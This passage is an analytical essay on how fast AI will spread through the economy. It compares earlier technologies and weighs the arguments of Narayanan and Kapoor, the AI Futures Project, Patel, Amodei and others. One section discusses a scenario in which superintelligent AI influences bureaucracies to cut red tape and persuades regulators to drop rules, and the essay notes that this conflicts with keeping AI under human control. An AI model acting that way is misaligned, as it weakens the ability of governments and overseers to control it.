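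Dating AI from the 1950s is harder to defend. Fink and colleagues date electricity from 1882, when commercial power stations opened, rather than from Michael Faraday's discovery of electromagnetic induction in 1831. Counting AI from the Dartmouth workshop would be like counting electricity from Faraday's discovery. The result depends heavily on whether the technology is defined as the chatbot, the language model or AI as a whole, and anyone extrapolating the trend has to use one definition throughout.

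### Appliances, apps or electricity

Most of the technologies in Epoch AI's fit are consumer electronics, which it concedes may not be the best comparison. A household had to buy a refrigerator and find room for it. People only had to visit a website to use ChatGPT, and most never paid (about 5% of users had a paid subscription in April 2025). A chatbot is closer to an app in cost and effort, so it is not surprising that it spread faster than the refrigerator.

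The internet is a harder test because early users could reach it over existing telephone lines. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, an earlier edition of Anthropic's series, that the internet took around five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two. They also note that the personal computer took 20 years from its mass-market launch in 1981 to reach most American homes, and that electricity took more than 30 years to reach farms after it had reached cities. AI still spread faster than the internet, but its lead over the internet is much smaller than its lead over the appliances.

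The best-known illustration of AI's speed is a chart of how long various products took to reach 100 million users. ChatGPT took about two months, years less than Instagram or Netflix. Epoch AI reproduces the chart to support its conclusion that AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology, and names Pokémon Go and Threads as possible exceptions.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the chart of how quickly ChatGPT reached 100 million users perhaps the most misleading item in the debate. They object that the other products on the chart had handicaps. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter were of little use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix charged a subscription for a limited catalogue. ChatGPT was useful on its first day and had enormous publicity, so many of its first 100 million users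 were merely curious. Threads grew at least as fast and then disappointed. Their main objection is that two months is too short for people to change how they work, which is the stage where they expect delays.

Most of this is right. The chart shows only that people can try a new AI product almost at once. It also uses the number of users, when the share of potential users would be a fairer measure, since far more people were online in 2022 than when Instagram started in 2010.

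Narayanan and Kapoor point out that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later, so growth had slowed sharply once curious people had tried it. This part of their criticism has held up less well, because growth then picked up again. Figures that Epoch AI takes from press reports show 110 million users in January 2024, 350 million in December and 500 million in April 2025. The exact numbers are unreliable. Fink and colleagues report roughly 500 million unique monthly users by the middle of 2023, so they must be counting something different. But the rise during 2024 is too large to be explained by differences in how users are counted, and a fad would not have produced it.

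The right comparison depends on what is being forecast. Apps and the internet are good guides to how quickly people will try chatbots, and they point to a few years. A bank that wants AI to approve loans has to change its records, procedures and staffing, so it is more like a factory owner converting to electric power. The household data don't cover that kind of adoption, because a family that got electric light had no production line to rearrange.

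Producers sometimes adopt new technology quickly. According to WIPO, genetically modified cotton covered 80% of American cotton land in roughly ten years, and South Africa reached that level in five, partly because approval was simpler. But these farmers were replacing one seed with another. By contrast, direct reduced iron, an alternative to the blast furnace, took six decades to reach 1% of its market. The case for extrapolating the trend to AI is strongest for uses that are as easy to adopt as a new seed.

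### How earlier forecasts have fared

Epoch AI has also extrapolated business use. It used data from Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, on the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI products. It reweighted the data to match the mix of American industries. The share was approaching 40% in 2025, and an S-shaped curve fitted to the data reached about 80% by 2028. Epoch AI calls the fit naive and is wary of the data, since Ramp's customers may be quicker than other firms to try new things.

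Another weakness is that the early part of an S-shaped curve contains very little information about where the curve will level off. In the district of 1,000 firms, the number of owners rose from 20 to 149 in three years and eventually approached 1,000. If only 500 of the firms had any use for the machine, and owners showed it only to those, the number would still reach 139 in the third year, a difference that would be easy to miss in real data, but it would level off at 500. The 80% therefore depends heavily on the assumption that nearly all businesses will eventually want to pay for AI.

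Most forecasts whose dates have passed were too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Most members of a forecasting panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

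Revenue even exceeded the projection in *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, although Todd reports that events as a whole moved at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. However, Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

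Forecasts of what AI can do have a more mixed record, with accuracy varying by period. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40% for the end of 2025, and the actual best was 40.7%. Todd had expected 32% at the end of 2026, but reports that the best score had reached 94% by September of that year.

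This record supports the extrapolators' conclusion more than their method. The panel members were predicting a year or two ahead, not extrapolating from adoption lags since the telegraph, and errors over 18 months are weak evidence about the next 15 years. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of spread, because it rises when existing customers spend more.

The forecasts did much worse on AI's effects than on the technology itself, or had much less to get right. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year forecast up to 2026. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes his technical predictions as eerily accurate and his social ones as wrong overall, even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, even though AI's use and revenue beat their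 expectations over the same 18 months.

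## The case that quick uptake does not mean quick economic impact

AI's use has grown fast with little effect on GDP. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain this by arguing that AI will transform the economy over decades, however quickly people start using it.

The view that AI is a "normal" technology is less sceptical than the word suggests, since it also counts electricity and the internet as normal. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* places its expectations for AI's effect on jobs towards the aggressive end of the range among economists. The view treats gradual change over decades as the median outcome, but attaches no probabilities to it.

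### Four stages and what slows each one

In this argument, the path from a technical advance to its economic effects has four stages: invention, products, early adoption and adaptation. Narayanan's slides illustrate them with large language models. The model is the invention, a code editor with AI built in is a product, and individuals who use AI to create simple apps are early adopters. The slides' example of adaptation is "extreme personalization", which presumably means that people have software made for them instead of all buying the same programs.

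Invention is slow when researchers concentrate on popular ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is the neural network, the basis of today's AI, which the field neglected for decades. They also cite an analysis of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining recognition in fields that publish more papers. This limit on invention is the least convincing of the four. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that an OpenAI model has since disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. But Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends much more on the limits on the other three stages.

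Turning a method into a product takes time when mistakes can do serious damage. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. This process took over two decades because developers could not safely put a thousand times more cars on the road after each improvement. Many companies also depend on unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry, or even in each firm.

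In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputes the driving example. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so he concludes that self-driving cars took decades because their software learned inefficiently, and that future AI may need far less data. This is a good reply about learning, but it doesn't settle how long testing takes. Fatal crashes are rare, so even a car that learned to drive in a day would have to cover an enormous distance before anyone could show that it was safer than a human.

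Early adoption can go only as fast as people learn what a product is good for and which of its errors to watch for. The guide gives the example of OpenAI sending engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides. This suggests that the model was not enough by itself.

Adaptation covers changes that no single user can make, such as new laws or a new division of labour in a firm. It is the least predictable stage because it often requires many parties to act together. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm in the delay. The essay uses the example of factories, which gained little from electric power until owners redesigned the whole building. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*,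 adds that society resists change more now than in earlier industrial transformations, and that most people have yet to get a tangible new good from AI.

A delay at one of these stages can also hold up the others, because developers learn from early users what is wrong with a product, and firms reorganise around products that already work.

### Why faster access saves so little time

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that deployment is not diffusion. If so, the number of people with access to a chatbot is a poor guide to how many use it, for how long and for what. In their view, adoption lags have fallen over the long run mainly because the wait for access is shorter, and the later stages could be as slow as ever. They estimate in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that removing the wait "probably made diffusion slightly faster".

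People used to learn a technology while they waited to afford it, which is one reason to expect so small a gain from faster access. Narayanan and Kapoor recall getting online in the 1990s, when a computer was too expensive for many homes. People tried the internet at work or at a friend's house, so they had some practice by the time they could afford a connection. Suppose a family waited five years for prices to fall and spent three of those years learning the basics elsewhere. If the family had been given a free computer on the first day, it would still have needed three years to learn, so it would have saved two years rather than five.

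In their view, the same change explains why AI seems to be spreading at unprecedented speed. Everyone gets each new capability at once and has to decide straight away whether to use it. People mostly decide not to, but having to make the decision repeatedly feels like rapid change.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that faster access matters little is most plausible for the rich countries where inventions tend to appear first. The telephone, for example, took 70 years to reach half of American households, even though the United States had no adoption lag to shorten. The claim is much weaker for countries that used to wait a long time for new technologies. Comin and Hobijn estimate that steamships reached Nigeria 171 years after their invention, and in a case like that the wait for arrival may well be the longest stage of a technology's spread.

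### Reasoning models and personal computers

The guide's most striking evidence is how few people used reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and do better on hard questions. Almost a year after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day, although millions could have done so with one click. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, gives separate figures of under 1% for free users and under 7% for paying users. Only about one user in twenty paid, so the overall share cannot have been much above 1%.

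Low use of reasoning models may have explanations other than slow habits. People who want a recipe or a polite email have little need for a reasoning model. Users also had to pick the model from a menu, and many probably didn't know what the names meant. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to reason, and the guide reports that use of reasoning then rose dramatically. OpenAI removed this obstacle by redesigning the product, without waiting for users to change. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a model and a product, but it does little to show that people's habits hold adoption back for years.

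Narayanan and Kapoor question a survey that others had cited as proof that AI was spreading quickly. It found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for the PC after three years. They object that PCs were expensive while a chatbot can be free, and that the survey compares the number of users but not the hours they spent. They conclude that, depending on the measure, people may well have adopted generative AI much more slowly than the PC.

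Total use per adult is the share of adults who use a technology multiplied by the average hours per user. AI had twice the PC's share of users, so total use of the PC was higher only if the average PC user spent more than twice as long on it as the average AI user spent on AI. That is easy to believe if the typical PC user was an office worker who typed for most of the day and the typical chatbot user asked a few questions a week. But Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure for hours spent on early PCs, so they show only that AI's lead might disappear on this measure.

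*ai is not normal technology* rejects the comparison and proposes social media, search engines and smartphones as better matches for AI, all of which spread widely within years. It also objects that a survey of adults misses the AI that companies run inside their own software, along with many of the heaviest individual users. This objection is sound, so the 40% figure understates AI's spread. For example, a bank customer whose complaint is sorted by an AI system would not report using AI, and a survey of adults does not cover the bank.

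The PC is still a closer precedent for AI's economic impact than the proposed alternatives, search engines and social media. Those are mostly consumer products, and a firm could let its staff use Google without reorganising anything.

Alexander instead criticizes the focus on hours, pointing out that Amazon has changed retailing even though the average person spends only a few minutes a week on it. Time spent is a poor measure of importance. But by the same reasoning, neither hours of use nor the number of users can settle whether AI is having economic effects faster than the PC did.

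### Old statistics in high-stakes decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where errors do serious harm. *Against Predictive Optimization*, an earlier paper they co-wrote, covers about 50 applications in which organisations make decisions about individuals by predicting, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of abuse. Most of these systems apply simple regression, a decades-old technique, to a few hand-picked variables. More complex modern machine learning methods are rare, and the researchers found no transformers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that in these fields AI's spread lags its development by decades, largely for safety reasons.

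A tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. In testing, the tool was therefore partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made, and in real use that information came too late to help. Such mistakes are harder to find in more complex models with many inputs. Regulation adds further delays, through the approval of medical devices in the United States and the European Union's rules for high-risk AI.

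This evidence has two weaknesses. The sepsis story gives hospitals a good reason to be slow, but it doesn't show that they were, because they did buy the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued in *AI Snake Oil* that nobody can predict people's behaviour well. In a 2024 discussion of the book, Narayanan attributed this to inherent limits on predicting human behaviour rather than to the technology. If so, a court would gain very little by replacing its regression with a transformer, and its failure to do so is weak evidence of how fast people will adopt a useful improvement.

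### Doctors and lawyers who did not wait

Alexander's main reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong kind of AI and the wrong adopters. A hospital that wanted a prediction tool in the 2010s had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the tool to its records and train its staff. A doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just types in the treatment plan. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Alexander adds that much of this use bypasses the employer or breaks its rules, and concludes that the speed of adoption will depend on the most aggressive adopters and very little on the most cautious.

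In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond with a different survey. They report that the American Medical Association also found that a majority of doctors use AI, but this includes having it transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% is too wide for both surveys to have measured the same thing. "Clinical decisions" may cover looking up a dosage, and doctors may under-report use that their hospital forbids. Without a comparison of the two questionnaires, the safest reading is that light use was common by 2024 and that the growth of diagnostic use is uncertain.

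Even on Alexander's figures, unofficial adoption bypasses only some of the steps between a new technology and its economic impact. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT has not changed how many patients the hospital admits, how many nurses it employs or what it charges. The patients may get better care, which matters a great deal, but the hospital's productivity would hardly change until its managers reorganised around the time saved, and they can't do that if they don't know their doctors use AI. Unofficial adoption refutes the idea that high-stakes professions will wait decades before using AI, but it leaves mostly intact the claim that quick uptake does not mean quick economic impact.

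The exceptions are people with no institution to reorganise. A lawyer who works alone can take more clients as soon as AI speeds up the drafting. Alexander also quotes Reddit users who advise each other to skip the doctor and ask ChatGPT. If many patients did so, demand for appointments would fall even if no hospital had adopted AI.

Aggressive adopters can also fail. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars and find that the more cautious ones had more commercial success. Waymo, the most cautious, leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence after expanding faster and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are a small sample, and regulators watched this industry unusually closely. Companies that take more risks may well do better in industries where nobody can revoke their licence.

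The AI Futures Project's scenario depends on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and the armed forces, so how quickly hospitals and law firms adopt AI hardly matters to it. The laboratories face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone, so most of the usual barriers don't apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. The two sides are therefore partly forecasting different things, since AI could change military power or research long before it changes national productivity.

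### Why better models would not change their forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because most of the delay comes from outside the technology. Suppose, for example, that an insurer takes 20 days to settle a claim. Staff spend two days reading documents and writing letters, and the other 18 days are spent waiting for medical records and a legally required review. An AI that did the reading and writing instantly would cut the total to 18 days, and even a model a hundred times more capable would not reduce it further.

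The guide reports that this pattern comes up repeatedly. Earlier computer systems have already sped up the easy parts of a job, and regulation or some other outside constraint keeps the other parts slow. In some fields the gains may cancel out. If AI helps both sides in a lawsuit write ten times as many motions, neither side is better off and the judge has more to read.

High test scores don't imply quick economic impact either. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam tests recall and application of legal knowledge, while much of a lawyer's work consists of judgements that are hard to mark. Narayanan and Kapoor add that automation makes a task cheap, and people then move on to tasks that machines can't yet do. On this view, human work would still be needed even if a model could do every job in today's economy.

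The argument is weakest where it assumes that more capable AI can't shorten the outside delays. One of the essay's own examples is already out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that social media companies still needed people to write around a million lines of code to turn a recommendation model into a product. A year later, *ai is not normal technology* reported that AI had written about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Writing code was a large part of the work of making products, and better models have reduced it. The third camp's case depends on whether they can do the same for the rest of the work of adoption. The insurer's 18 days would also shrink if an AI system could obtain the medical records and the law allowed it to carry out the review.

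### What would count as evidence against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor reject much of the usual evidence in this debate. When their essay gained readers after GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, they told those readers that they might have misunderstood it. Their forecast doesn't require capabilities to stall, so it isn't supported by a weak release or undermined by a breakthrough. They also decline to describe the world in 2035, because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. This makes their view hard to refute, since a forecast of change over decades is compatible with almost any economic statistics from its first few years.

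The essay makes two specific predictions. AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *ai is not normal technology* regards both predictions as already failing. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public, remained about 20% behind the best human forecasters and could match them by mid-2027. Even then, the forecasting prediction would hold until AI was clearly better. On persuasion, the main evidence is a study in which GPT-4 beat humans in most debates when given personal information about its opponents. But people can change their opinion in a debate without acting against their own interests. In any case, both predictions concern what AI can do, and either could fail without the economy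 changing any faster.

A better test would be an industry where AI can clearly do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for evaluating AI agents, into a warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to have transformative effects in a particular field. They expect their claims about non-technical barriers to face a much harder test at that point. If hospitals or insurers reorganised within two or three years of reaching it, that would be strong evidence against the forecast of decades. Agents will probably reach that level first in software, but adoption is easier there because programmers need no licence and already do most of their work on a computer.

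They do name recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help, as one development that could overturn their whole framework. Their position has softened. In the main text of the 2025 guide, they said that their thesis held even if AI learned to improve itself, and conceded only in a footnote that they would then be more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave self-improvement as an example. Narayanan still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

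In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated in November the central claim that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than progress in capabilities does. They also founded a research organisation, STABL, to gather evidence on self-improvement, the pace of diffusion and the bottlenecks. A book on the framework is due in 2027. The exception for self-improvement is large, because the AI Futures Project predicted in 2025 that AI would begin to improve itself within two to ten years.

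## The case that AI breaks the pattern by doing its own adoption work

In forecasting slow change, Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people will do most of the work of putting AI to use, as they did with earlier technologies. People had to redesign factories around steam engines and teach office workers to use personal computers. The third camp argues that a sufficiently capable AI could do this work itself, which would make past delays a poor guide to how long AI adoption will take.

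In *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* (2024), the writer Jason Crawford argued from history that such change is slow. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to power ships and locomotives. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries after Newcomen's engine. Crawford guessed that the transition to AI would also take decades.

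Readers replied in the comments that people had been the bottleneck in all these transitions. One reasoned that fitting a new technology into an existing process takes a certain number of hours of skilled engineering, so it should take far less calendar time if AI can supply those hours. Another expected this to shorten the transition from decades to months or years. But their argument is about adoption, and part of the delay Crawford describes was in invention. Early engines were heavy and wasted coal, and engineers had to invent better ones before ships or railways could use them.

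Suppose a wholesaler wants AI to handle customer orders. Someone has to connect the model to the stock database, work out the unwritten rules about who gets credit, test the system on old orders, train the staff and document it for the auditors. Consultants might spend a year on this. An AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out long tasks, could write the connecting code, infer the credit rules from old emails, run the tests overnight, answer the staff's questions and draft the audit file. Someone at the wholesaler would still have to approve the result.

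The argument has three versions, which depend on increasingly capable AI. The most modest is that AI is easy to adopt because it works much like a new colleague. A stronger version is that agents make the work of adoption cheap, even for firms that have to change a lot. The boldest is that much more capable AI will overcome whatever obstacles remain, including regulation.

### Adopting AI like hiring a colleague

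In the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Alexander compares AI to a colleague. A lawyer can consult a chatbot like a paralegal, and a politician can consult it like a staff member, so neither has to learn a new way of working. Alexander thought in 2025 that AI was close to replacing such staff but could not yet do so fully.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares advanced AI to a skilled immigrant. An economy may take decades to absorb a new machine, but an experienced and enterprising immigrant looks for work that needs doing and starts almost at once. One of Crawford's readers doubted that the typical immigrant settles in so quickly, and regulated professions are a clear exception. A surgeon who moves to the United States usually has to repeat years of hospital training to be licensed to operate there, even if they already have the skill. An AI surgeon would presumably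 meet at least as much suspicion.

Another reader, who runs the website Gwern.net, argued that the speed of adoption depends on whether AI helps a worker or replaces one. Artists may take decades to learn everything new software can do for them, but a customer can stop hiring artists in minutes. This reader had been asking artists about decorative initial letters for the site, which would probably have taken months of correspondence and cost thousands of dollars, and gave up the search the night image generators became good enough. This is close to the most favourable example for fast adoption, because a website's owner needs nobody's approval to change how it looks.

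### Missing abilities or slow diffusion

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the same comparison to argue that AI isn't good enough yet. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) dismisses slow diffusion as "cope", a comforting excuse. Firms hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and they can easily choose badly. AI should be easier to take on, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with its other copies. A firm that was happy with one copy could start another. Patel concludes that if firms still hire people for work AI can supposedly do, AI must lack some of the abilities the work requires.

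Patel thinks the main ability AI lacks is learning on the job. At a dinner, a biologist described having to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem that developers could easily train a model to solve. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so someone would have to train a model for this laboratory, then another for the next small task. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to train them separately for each small task. Until AI can learn the way they do, it will create adoption work as well as do it.

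Patel thinks AI may need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do, but expects AI with human abilities to spread extremely quickly. For the next few years, this forecast looks much like Narayanan and Kapoor's, but the two views interpret today's modest economic effects differently. If Patel is right, these effects reflect the limits of current models and can't be used to predict how fast a more capable AI would spread.

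As evidence, Patel points out that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and puts the revenue of AI laboratories four orders of magnitude lower. The gap was probably nearer three, since Anthropic alone was earning $9 billion to $10 billion a year by the end of 2025. The gap has also narrowed quickly. Patel expected AI models to start earning hundreds of billions by 2030, but by Todd's count OpenAI and Anthropic together had already passed $100 billion a year in July 2026. But revenue rises both when models improve and when customers adopt them, so these figures can't show whether weak models or slow adoption had been holding it back.

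Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed with Patel in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said that slow diffusion is real and isn't due only to the models' limitations. He said AI would spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

Amodei's example is Claude Code, which a developer can install and start using immediately. Startups still adopt it many months before a large food company does. The company's lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool, its leaders have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and its managers have to plan the rollout to 3,000 developers. Some firms want it enough to shortcut their usual purchasing process.

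This comparison is stronger evidence than the revenue figures, because both kinds of customer are buying the same product. If missing abilities alone explained the delay, the startup and the food company should adopt the product at about the same time, unless the food company's code is much harder to work on. But a delay of many months is far shorter than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Amodei also sells the product, so he has an interest in describing customers as eager.

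Amodei apparently acts on the belief in a delay. He puts roughly even odds on AI matching a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, but allows another one to five years before such AI earns trillions of dollars. Anthropic has to order computing power a year or two ahead. If it bought enough for $1 trillion of annual revenue and the revenue came a year late, it would go bankrupt, so Amodei buys less than the fastest forecast would justify.

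### Whether skills from simulations carry over to real firms

Agents can take over adoption work only if they are reliable inside real organisations. In April 2025, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Narayanan discussed how agents might become reliable in a conversation titled *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan argued that agents will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in these organisations, and that this limits how fast they can improve.

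Cotra suggested that AI could learn most of what it needs from games, code and other simulations, where practice is easy, and then learn a real job from little experience. In Cotra's illustration, ten million practice runs on video games might cut the real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to 10,000. A law firm that handles 10,000 cases a year could supply that many examples in one year instead of a thousand. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a similar hope among people who expect rapid progress, that an AI with superhuman coding skills will have learned to manage complex work in general.

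They also disagreed about why agents made so many mistakes. Cotra thought agents lacked two skills, noticing their own errors and learning from few examples, and could become reliable quite suddenly once they had both. Narayanan emphasised the consequences of mistakes. A poor report from a research assistant wastes the reader's time, but a shopping agent's mistake spends real money.

Narayanan also thought that models often misunderstood their situation. Narayanan played rock-paper-scissors with a new model, let it go first, and won every time. Asked why, a model might answer that its opponent must be good at reading robot minds. It had not understood that players normally move at the same time, while in a chat the second player sees the first player's move. A later model noticed that Narayanan was choosing moves to beat it but still got confused about whose turn it was.

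Narayanan named several results that would count against a speed limit. One was developers building a real-world skill mostly in the laboratory, such as planning a wedding or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. Another was an agent that could do the shopping reliably, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. A general assistant that could send emails and book flights by 2026, and did so well enough that people wanted to use it, would be "a big shift". These tests are more useful than the predictions about forecasting and persuasion in *AI as Normal Technology*, because they concern the work that agents would have to do inside a firm.

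By February 2026 agents could do part of the work of adoption. Amodei said that scores on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months, but that unreliable computer use was still holding back deployment. People did not often complain that coding agents lacked experience at a company, because the agents could read the company's code and learn much of what a new programmer learns in six months.

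Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of its knowledge is written down. Patel had spent years trying to build AI tools for jobs such as choosing the best clips from an interview transcript, but still hired people. Patel rated the models' work at perhaps seven out of ten and had no way to coach them as one would an employee. The wholesaler's agent would have the same difficulty if a manager knew the credit rules but had never written them down. Adoption work should therefore get cheaper first in firms that keep good records.

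In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, the economist Kevin Bryan (2025) doubts that even reliable agents would bring benefits quickly. Bryan ranks the requirements for a useful agent by difficulty. The firm has to explain the task and make sure that the agent tries to do it. The agent then has to succeed when other people and agents respond to it, get the information it needs from them, and have permission from partners, customers and regulators. Even if engineers solve the first two problems, Bryan expects the benefits to lag behind the technology, "perhaps by many years".

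Suppose a carmaker asks an AI agent to buy parts. Workers who would lose from a new part may hide how useful it is, and managers whose careers depend on the choice will try to influence the agent. The agent could draft a 20,000-page contract covering every contingency, but someone would have to sign it, and it isn't clear that a person should be liable for a contract too long to understand. A human buyer faces the same office politics, so these problems also weaken the comparison with a new colleague.

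Bryan's historical parallel is a farmer in 1885 who could foresee electric light in the kitchen and a faster drive to market. But the larger gains came from tractors and electric pumps, which depended on new ploughs, bigger farms, grain silos, mechanics and rural power grids. Many of the benefits had still not arrived thirty years later. AI could help to design a plough or plan a grid, but it would have more trouble persuading neighbouring farmers to sell the land needed for bigger farms.

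### Using more capable AI to overcome regulation

The AI Futures Project expects AI to help with this kind of obstacle too. In its scenario, AI laboratories first use AI to speed up their own research until they have superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. They can then use it on other bottlenecks, for example by "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape". The project concedes that industry would be harder, especially where firms need robots or have to refit factories, but it doesn't think these barriers are insurmountable.

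This is the least developed version of the argument. An approval office might use AI to read applications faster, which would save time without changing the rules. Persuading officials to drop a safety test would change the rules, and voters or courts could reverse the decision. The project's evidence that AI already influences policy is the suspicion, denied by the government, that American officials used a chatbot to work out tariff rates in 2025. Even if they did, the chatbot's advice didn't shorten any approval process.

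There is also disagreement about whether people should let this happen. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of AI as an agent that shapes its own future and recommend treating it as a tool that people keep under control. An AI that persuaded regulators to drop their rules would be hard to describe as such a tool. Governments could forbid such uses, but their power to do so is one of the obstacles that the AI Futures Project expects AI to weaken.

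Some people who expect very capable AI still expect slow change. Amodei points out that a newly discovered cure still needs testing, manufacture and approval. He says Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach the public, and polio persists in remote places decades after the first vaccine. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, and says this guess is not based on pessimism about the models. At that rate, the economy would be about 16% larger after thirty years than without AI.

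AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey with a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. If machines could do every task, they could do the tasks involved in adoption, so a 69-year gap is hard to reconcile with the third camp's argument. But the answers may not be very coherent. The date for full automation was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, and Sarma and colleagues note that different wording can shift forecasts by ten to fifteen years.

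### Whose adoption matters

These forecasts depend partly on which adopters one has in mind. Cotra pointed out to Narayanan that the most cautious institutions, such as those in medicine and law, determine when AI takes over the last job. The first drastic consequences could come much earlier, wherever people adopt AI fastest, especially from harmful uses that regulation does not restrain.

The AI Futures Project's scenario depends on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. The project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also notes that the US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than the scenario had predicted. Neither figure shows that governments or armed forces have changed how they work. Officials can use a chatbot, as doctors do, without their department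 reorganising anything, and the project admits that it doesn't know the details of military use.

The case is stronger for the AI laboratories, which face few of the usual barriers. Cotra worries that they will apply AI mainly to their own research and put little effort into products, so that the rest of the world would see few effects until a far more capable system arrived. Narayanan thought this unlikely, arguing that AI has to learn much of what it needs from real use, and predicted that effects outside the laboratories would be gradual whatever happened inside them. But Narayanan said that evidence of laboratories letting AI lead teams and handle large purchases would substantially change that view, and supported rules to make such evidence public.

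There is less disagreement about attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They separate their argument about jobs, which rests on slow diffusion, from their argument about misuse, which rests on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. So even by their account, slow diffusion is no reason to worry less about cyberattacks.

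Slow adoption by organisations may even make matters worse, because defenders usually belong to organisations. A criminal can try a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital has to find money and staff before it can use the same model to look for weaknesses in its systems. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the poorly defended, and want governments to invest in protecting them. They also argue that biological attacks are harder to speed up, because the attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information.

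### Self-improvement and the spread of AI

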